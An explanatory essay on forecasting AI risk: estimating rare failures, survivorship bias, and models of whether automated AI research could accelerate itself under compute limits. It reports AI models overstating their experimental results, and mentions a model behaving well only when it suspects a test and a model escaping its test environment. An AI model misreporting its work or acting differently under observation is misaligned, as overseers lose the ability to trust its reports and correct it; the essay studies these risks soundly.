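Developers would like to estimate how likely rare failures are before any occur. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates that simple testing would take about 10 million attempts to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10%. Much rarer failures matter too, because even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times with a billion people continuously running AI agents (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026).

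In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each test question, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even if it hadn't given one. They converted these probabilities to a scale on which the highest values often lie close to a straight line, fitted a line to the top ten from 900 questions, and extended it to predict the worst of 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

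The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that the test set contains the kinds of questions that cause the worst failures. If these assumptions fail, the forecast can be too low, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They gave eleven language models toxic prompts from real users and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. They then trained models to fail more predictably, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60 in their two main experiments.

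*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts, but in an easier test. Its 7,725 questions were randomly divided into a test set and a simulated deployment set. They were paraphrases of only 309 originals, so versions of the same question could end up in both sets. Real users are likely to ask things that nobody put in the test set.

Weather forecasting has a similar difficulty. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), AI weather models that learn from past data do worse than physical models on record-breaking weather. A physical model contains laws that still hold in a storm bigger than any on record. AI safety has no equivalent yet, though some researchers are trying to build one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the probability of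 catastrophic behaviour from a model's internal workings, without finding an example of it. For example, if a catastrophe required 20 independent internal features to be active at once, each with a probability of 1%, its probability would be 10^−40. When the centre described this approach in 2024, the approach had not outperformed importance sampling, a standard method that deliberately provokes failures and then adjusts the estimate to account for this.

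Looking inside the model would also help with a problem that questioning it cannot solve. The Alignment Research Center points out that a model with harmful aims might behave well whenever it suspects a test, so its highest scores for harmful behaviour would come from the rare tests it failed to recognise.

These forecasts apply to a finished model as it receives more questions, and they can help a company decide whether to release it. They can't predict what the next training run will produce, because the next model will have its own tail, and nobody can sample from it before the run.

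### Records that only survivors can read

Extinction, the most extreme case of survivorship bias, creates a further problem for safety records because every survivor has a perfect record. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 civilisations, each carries out ten dangerous experiments. Each experiment has a 1% chance of causing extinction for half of the civilisations and a 50% chance for the other half. On average, about 452 of the low-risk civilisations and 0.5 of the high-risk ones survive. Since nearly all survivors belong to the low-risk group, a survivor can reasonably conclude that its own risk was probably low.

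The puzzle is harder if all 1,000 civilisations face the same risk and none of them knows whether it is 1% or 50%. Survivors will see ten successes either way. Some philosophers conclude that the record is no evidence about the risk, since nobody could have observed anything else. Others think people should favour the theory on which more observers like them exist, which gives the same result as the ordinary calculation. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that survival is some evidence. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, the prisoner could not have observed his own death, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose.

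For AI, this puzzle has made little difference so far. Past models were almost certainly too weak to kill everyone, which explains the clean record without having to account for worlds where everyone died. The puzzle would matter more after a series of runs that could have caused extinction. Even then, accidents that leave survivors would stay in the record, so developers could still learn from near misses, such as a model that got out of its test environment before someone shut it down.

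## Calculating whether AI research can accelerate itself

Fully automated AI research may have a threshold above which it speeds itself up. Each improvement in AI adds research effort, but the next improvement tends to be harder to find, so progress accelerates only if effort grows fast enough to make up for the added difficulty.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary set of chips that runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third 4.5, each doubling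 takes less time than the one before.

| Papers each doubling takes | Months for the first three doublings | r |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many as the last | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Twice as many | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 |

The last column gives the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

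### The growth equation

For real research, most modellers use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is the current research effort. (A constant that only sets the units is left out here.) Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

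The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually assume a lower value, because researchers duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.7, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 62%.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress at half the rate once efficiency has doubled.

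While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation with a fixed stock of chips, E grows in proportion to A, because AI that is twice as efficient can run as twice as many copies. Replacing E with A in the equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with efficiency if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β.)

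The step from E to A is simplest if better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI, which lets the company run more copies. If they reduce the compute needed to train AI, the company gets a more capable model instead, and the modeller has to assume that research effort still rises in proportion. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable".

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, because the equation also covers human research. If efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, r is about 1.

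### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues work through an example using estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three fields of AI. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, about as long as software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency.

Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The doublings take 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, until the ninth takes about two weeks. By then 17 months have passed, efficiency has risen about 500-fold, and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that takes a year today would take about five weeks.

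The example starts at today's pace, but full automation might increase the workforce enormously from the first day. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher one working day. That would equal the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Forethought guesses that such a workforce could cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the same series would reach ten times that pace in under four months.

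But the first AI able to do all the research might need a lot of compute to run. Forethought points out that if it needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

The estimated value of λ, 1.40, is odd because the standard model assumes that λ is at most 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped each other more than they duplicated each other's work. One possible explanation is that companies were also buying more computing power while hiring, and some of the progress it produced is counted as the researchers' in the estimate.

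The choice affects the timing even if r stays the same, because r, the ratio of λ to β, determines whether progress accelerates, while the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. With λ = 1 and r still 1.39, β is 0.72 and each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, so the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months.

### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. Their 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability if the model is right, are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third field. The last two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

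Progress could still be fast for a while. Forethought considers a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling after automation takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first year. If efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, the same gain would take almost two years. With r = 3, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than five days.

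The estimates could also be wrong in ways that the intervals don't cover. They come from years when companies were buying far more computing power each year, and some algorithms, such as the transformer, help mainly in very large training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, such algorithms would help less, so the true r could be lower than the historical estimates.

On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use. They also count a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If greater capability is worth more than that, research effort would grow faster than estimated.

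Counting researchers is another problem. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in each field. This misses useful work in neighbouring fields, which could make the estimate of r too high or too low, depending on whether the field or its neighbours grew faster.

The equation may also not hold during an intelligence explosion. Economists have mostly checked it against technologies that improved by a few percent a year. It has never been tested on a workforce of millions that appears within months, which may be too many to work usefully in parallel. Eventually r must fall below 1, because no algorithm can improve without limit, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

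Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion unless you already know the form of the equation. Returns that look too low now could rise later, and returns that look high enough could fall. I think the estimates show that acceleration after full automation is quite possible, but they are too close to the threshold and too uncertain to show that it is likely.

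### Generation time

Taken literally, the 17-month example reaches infinite efficiency about two months after the tenfold mark. This happens because the equation treats improvement as continuous, so every small gain immediately makes the researchers better. In reality, somebody has to build the improved system before it can do any research. Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one turn of this loop takes.

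If every generation takes at least a day, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so efficiency can't become infinite by then. That would require infinitely many generations before the date, so generation times would have to shrink towards zero.

The generations would also have to get shorter quickly enough. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length still grows without limit. But if the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a small fixed gain per generation would be enough to reach infinity.

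Training a leading model can take three months or more. Only five complete three-month generations fit into 17 months, so each would have to make AI about 3.5 times as efficient to match the 500-fold gain in Chan and colleagues' example.

You can also run their equation in three-month steps, so that the AI researchers improve only when a new model is ready. The first generation raises efficiency 1.4-fold, each later one raises it by more, and the ninth raises it 3.5-fold. Progress still accelerates, but its pace never becomes infinite and takes 27 months to reach ten times its starting level, ten months longer than without the steps.

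Shorter generations would reduce the delay. A company could keep improving the same model through post-training instead of starting from scratch, or use more efficient algorithms to finish its training runs sooner. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten a run can't also use it to train a more capable model. Some loops are much faster. For example, AI can redesign the software tools around a model within seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

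He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Automation would first shorten the generation time, so growth would speed up. Once the generation time couldn't fall any further, growth would settle at a very fast but steady rate, then level off as AI approached some limit. Even a steady tenfold pace would bring a decade of progress each year.

### Fifteen percent against nine

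These models assume that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition for the present situation, in which people still do part of it. Progress in AI capability keeps accelerating, with no growth in staff or chips, if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which plays the same role as r
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
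- how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient

They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Historically, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that each doubling of efficiency adds the same amount.

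With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency must double research effort. Spread over 4.5 points, that doubling is roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's leading model in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

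The fourfold gain is almost certainly too high for this purpose. It comes from employees' own estimates, and employees provide only part of what research needs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten its author's forecasts. Anthropic estimated that, for overall progress to double, AI would have to help its staff about ten times as much as it did then. The Redwood author finds that estimate implausible and guesses that speeding up researchers' work fivefold would be enough.

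Other figures give a lower result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 times for overall progress, based on METR's assessment of Anthropic, is about 3% per point, a fifth of what the condition requires. Naam estimated a similar shortfall.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If AI had made staff twice as productive by the twelfth point and four times as productive by the sixteenth, productivity would have risen 19% with each of the last four points. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

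The threshold is uncertain too. If the return to research were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%. The two studies define research effort differently, so their estimates aren't strictly interchangeable, but the gap between 9% and 15% is clearly smaller than the uncertainty about either figure.

It would also be hard to notice when AI crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Because that interval is about seven points wide, the index can't reliably measure the effect of a single point.

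### More copies or better researchers

So far, a single number has represented all progress in AI, which assumes that enough mediocre researchers could always replace a genius. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, instead separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but research can go no faster than the people doing the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the company has to spread the same compute over all of them.

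Each kind of improvement has its own r. For efficiency, the paper estimates that the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff grow by a factor of about 2.4. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. The paper uses METR's time horizon instead. It calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. It attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute. The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

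In 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied these inputs, both returns were above 1. This figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which makes it the more likely obstacle.

Efficiency also has the least consistent data. Published estimates of its growth range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and the lowest excludes all gains that depend on large training runs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

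The capability estimate may be too high because it assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Some short research tasks, such as deciding which of two ideas deserves a month of work, may be much harder for AI than long programming jobs.

The efficiency estimate may be too low because the model counts an AI's ability to choose experiments better than any person as efficiency, but the data only measure the resources AI needs to reach a fixed test score. The model also always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't describe full automation, which is where the 17-month example starts.

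### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published one of the most direct measurements of automation. According to *Efficiency vs Capability*, the company sorted its model development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

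If that 26% took no time and the rest continued as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The effect is probably larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%. By May, AI was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved. A straight line through the March and August figures would reach 100% in late 2027, but this is a poor forecast if companies automate the easiest work first.

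In October, Epoch AI tested a harder part of the job in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent one.

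These findings are compatible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, which includes deciding what to work on. A company could hand over a quarter of its work, most of it engineering, to models that can't yet invent a good training method. Epoch AI's test was small and very demanding. Most human researchers would also fail to match a leading new method. A company with millions of AI researchers would need only a few of them to succeed.

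Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks, drawn from OpenAI's research, that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

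*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for this uneven record. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers on AI that improves itself and found that self-improvement works best where the result can be checked reliably, such as by a proof checker or a program's tests. Without outside feedback, language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning, and trying to sometimes makes their answers worse. In nearly all the papers, a person still audits the outcome or a fixed external test defines success. The survey covers only published work, however, and AI companies may keep their most advanced systems secret.

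Choosing a research direction is hard to automate for the same reason, since it can take months to find out whether the choice was good. Chen and colleagues see a further difficulty in deciding which questions are worth testing, which better checking wouldn't solve.

If AI speeds up only the work that is easy to check, the result may be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, if training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero. Hardware also limits some gains, since a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

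A growth spurt could still lead to something bigger. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI built only to raise test scores might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. This method would be close to the one Byrnes thinks language models lack, and it could help with the tasks that had been hard to automate.

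## Checking whether computing power sets the limit

The estimates in the last section mostly assumed that better AI would produce more research even with no additional chips. People who expect limited computing power to slow AI progress doubt this. They argue that new training algorithms have to be tested, and tests take compute. A million brilliant AI researchers could propose a million ideas, but they would have to share the same chips to test them. More chips require new factories and data centres, which take years to build, so on this view AI progress can't outpace the growth of hardware.

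Taken literally, that conclusion is already false. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, report that the compute used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. Together, these gains are equivalent to compute growing more than tenfold a year. But algorithms and hardware improved over the same years, so these figures don't show how fast algorithms would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing. The reassurance holds only if extra researchers can't make up for missing experiments.

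### How easily researchers can replace chips

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Taxis and taxi drivers have a low elasticity, because a hundred drivers with one car can do little more than keep it on the road all night. Gas and electric heating have a high one. The usual formula, with equal weights on compute K and research labour L, is

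research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, and L then rises to 100 while K stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which gives 10. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and research effort is (0.5 + 5)², or about 30.

| Elasticity | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Most that labour alone can achieve |
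|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

If Chan and colleagues are right that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, a company with 2,000 human researchers would increase its labour about ten-thousandfold. Their estimate counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers. Each AI researcher would have a ten-thousandth of the experimental compute that a human researcher has now. Depending on the elasticity, this workforce could double research effort or multiply it by thousands.

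The ceiling for elasticities below 1 also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, lowering the weight on compute from 50% to 10% would raise the ceiling from twofold to tenfold. If companies spend their money efficiently, an input's weight equals its share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If experimental compute accounted for all the rest, the ceiling at the same elasticity would be only 1.5-fold.

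Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips would lead to an explosion. Above an elasticity of 1, the usual condition applies, that r (the returns to research effort) exceeds 1. At exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights r would have to be above 2. Chan and colleagues' average of 1.39 would be enough only if labour's weight were above 72%. Below an elasticity of 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because if it were true, human researchers alone could already have set off an explosion.

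### Opposite results from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other.

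The first model uses the raw amount of research compute, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58, well above the threshold. The second model instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run, which gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

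The same history leads to different conclusions in the two models. Suppose a company's research compute grows tenfold, but its largest AI system also takes ten times as much compute to train. The company can do ten times as much experimenting in the first model, while in the second it can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each one costs far more. Compute got cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily use people instead.

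There are good reasons to doubt both results. The first model uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the elasticity, and it changed it enormously. In one of Whitfill and Wu's checks, a different way of pricing compute lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran.

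The second model depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third for every company in every year, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. They therefore assumed that the number of full-size experiments stayed constant, although they were studying how that number affects research. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time.

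The ratio of compute used for experiments to compute used for final training runs is in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, with similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. That is a ratio of nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. An error that was always the same factor would not affect their results, but the discrepancy shows how little outsiders know about the input that matters most.

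Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. It would be much cheaper to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Erdil and Barnett's case for a fizzle

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating AI research alone probably wouldn't speed up AI progress dramatically. They accept that an explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But they think research also needs experimental data, and that a lack of it would soon hold research back.

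They have three pieces of evidence. Of the software fields they compared, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, and they calculate that a similar value would end an explosion before efficiency rose tenfold. Finally, researchers have been automating parts of their work for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and lately coding assistants, but this hasn't led to explosive scientific progress.

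None of this is strong evidence. A field that attracts a lot of money will buy more chips and also hire more people, so fast progress in AI doesn't show which of the two caused it. Factory machines are also a poor guide to experiments, because a researcher can save compute by choosing experiments well, and a factory worker has no similar way to get more car doors out of a press. The third argument is weaker now that METR estimates AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. But the estimate doesn't refute the compute argument, because it isn't evidence about research on a fixed stock of chips.

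Erdil and Barnett admit that the evidence is poor and that AI research could be an exception with an elasticity of 1 or more. They expect AI to accelerate growth enormously in the end, but by automating work across the whole economy, including chipmaking. That would be slower and much more visible than an explosion inside one company.

### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Compute could also hold back progress by making new algorithms less valuable. According to one widely cited estimate, algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where this gain came from.

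Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, to see how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made a difference of less than twofold. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains together predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Even after adding innovations they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

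Most of the missing gain appeared when they increased the scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the curves to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. A second change followed a similar pattern. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. Following Chinchilla's advice saves much more in a large training run than in a small one, where it saves little.

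At the scale of 2023, the reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. Switching to transformers accounts for 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction for another 3.7-fold. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. These figures are large extrapolations, since the biggest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights. The total also falls short of 22,000-fold.

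If the pattern is right, part of what looked like steady invention was growth in compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 to more than 350-fold at the scale of 2023, without any new invention. This kind of growth would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. Cunningham and colleagues report the resulting rates of improvement as about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. The historical estimates of r may therefore be too high for a period without new chips.

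But today's stock of chips is already very large, even if it stays fixed. If automated researchers found something as good as the transformer, they could use it at the scale of today's largest training runs and get the full benefit at once. They would miss only the further gains from adding more chips. Dependence on scale therefore makes a long explosion less likely, but it is little evidence of how large the next discovery could be.

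### Learning from small experiments

The compute argument is strongest if researchers can test ideas only at full size, but they already use smaller experiments where they can. In Whitfill and Wu's example, a company that can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed advantage doesn't change the elasticity, because it helps a human team just as much. To loosen the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

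Extrapolating from small experiments has both succeeded and failed for language models. Gundlach and colleagues found by comparing tiny models that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. But the flawed advice of 2020 also came from small experiments, and other researchers later traced the mistake partly to the experiments' size. The more recent success in forecasting test scores from hints, described earlier, suggests that extrapolation is improving. Large numbers of AI researchers might improve it further, and that research would take little compute.

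Good researchers can also save compute by choosing experiments more carefully or stopping the hopeless ones early. Some improvements, such as faster code, need hardly any large experiments. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments, but they reduce the compute needed for the final training run by the same proportion, so the company gains nothing if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest model.

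How companies divide their compute is indirect evidence of what they find useful. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. OpenAI evidently thought it would gain more from using these chips to run AI workers than from using them to run more experiments. But the share may have been tiny at first, and the preference could reverse once AI workers are plentiful and experiments are scarce.

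### What the brain suggests

A person learns to do research with far less practice than an AI model gets, which suggests that developers could get much more out of the chips they have. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, the engineer Jacob Cannell estimates that a brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 operations in its first 32 years, and that training GPT-4 took about 10^25. If leading training runs have kept growing 4.5-fold a year, three years of growth after GPT-4 would have brought them to about 10^27, or 100 to 10,000 times the brain's total. Some of the extra computation gives models knowledge that no single person has, so not all of it is wasted.

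Cannell himself is sceptical, because he thinks the brain is close to the best that practical engineering allows. By this he means that nobody could make it much better in one respect, such as energy use, without making it worse in another, such as size or speed. He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had argued that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires, which would leave an AI plenty of room to improve on it.

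His argument starts from a brain that performs 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10^−13 joules per operation. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which he considers too little for an ordinary circuit to work reliably. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes his physics.

Byrnes doesn't think the answer matters much. He replied that even if a human-level AI used a thousand times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less per hour than the minimum wage where he lives. Cannell's limit also applies to hardware, while a software-driven explosion happens on existing chips. Cannell's original essay, *Brain Efficiency*, didn't directly address the efficiency of the brain's software.

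Cannell and Byrnes disagree more seriously about learning methods. Cannell thinks that evolution and AI researchers arrived at essentially the same solution, large neural networks, so a vastly better one is unlikely to exist. Byrnes thinks the brain learns in a fundamentally different way. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that a single gaming chip could run a human-level AI at human speed, because such a chip performs nearly 10^14 operations a second and the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he adds that training it would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022.

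A commenter objected that Byrnes's comparison overrates the chip, because only a few of the brain's connections are active at any moment and chips handle such scattered activity badly. Cannell allows up to a factor of 100 for this. That would rule out a gaming chip, but a large company could easily supply the extra computing power.

Cannell's best argument is that retraining would take too long for an intelligence explosion to happen over a weekend. He assumes that each new level of ability takes ten times as much compute as the last. He counted about a million high-end AI chips in the world, which together could perform roughly 10^26 operations a day. If a human-level AI takes 10^26 operations to train, an AI that controlled every chip would need about 12 days to train the next level and nearly four months to train the one after that. The argument is convincing, but two levels beyond human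 ability in about four months would still be alarmingly fast. His count of chips is also out of date. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity now grows 3.3-fold a year.

### A limit on speed, and a weaker one on level

Even when an elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, the algorithms keep improving. Suppose research effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, so that r is 1, and extra effort speeds up progress in proportion. Full automation then raises effort fivefold, which is the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.7 in the earlier table. Progress after that depends on the supply of chips.

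| Years after automation | Efficiency on the old trend | After automation, chips fixed | After automation, chips keep tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 41 |
| 3 | 27 | 17 | 131 |

With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency jumps ahead and then falls behind the old trend in the third year, because the old trend relied on new chips and staff every year. If the supply of chips keeps tripling, efficiency gets ahead of the old trend by at most a factor of five, which is about a year and a half of progress. Much of that lead comes in the first year, which brings more than two years of progress. This would be a growth spurt rather than an intelligence explosion, and it is roughly what Erdil and Barnett expect.

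The evidence supports at most a limit on speed of this kind, and nobody knows how tight it is. With an elasticity of 0.5, the lead would be under eight months. With an elasticity of 2 and r above 1, the limit disappears until the algorithms can't improve any further. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is below that range and the other is above it.

The evidence for a limit on the level AI can reach is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a point set by the size of the training run, after which capability stops rising until the company gets more chips. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a milder version is possible. But the brain reaches human ability with less compute than a leading training run uses, so any ceiling set by today's chips is probably not below human level. Even a short burst of progress could therefore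 make a model dangerous, and a developer relying on slow chip production would have gained some time but no assurance about how capable the model would become.

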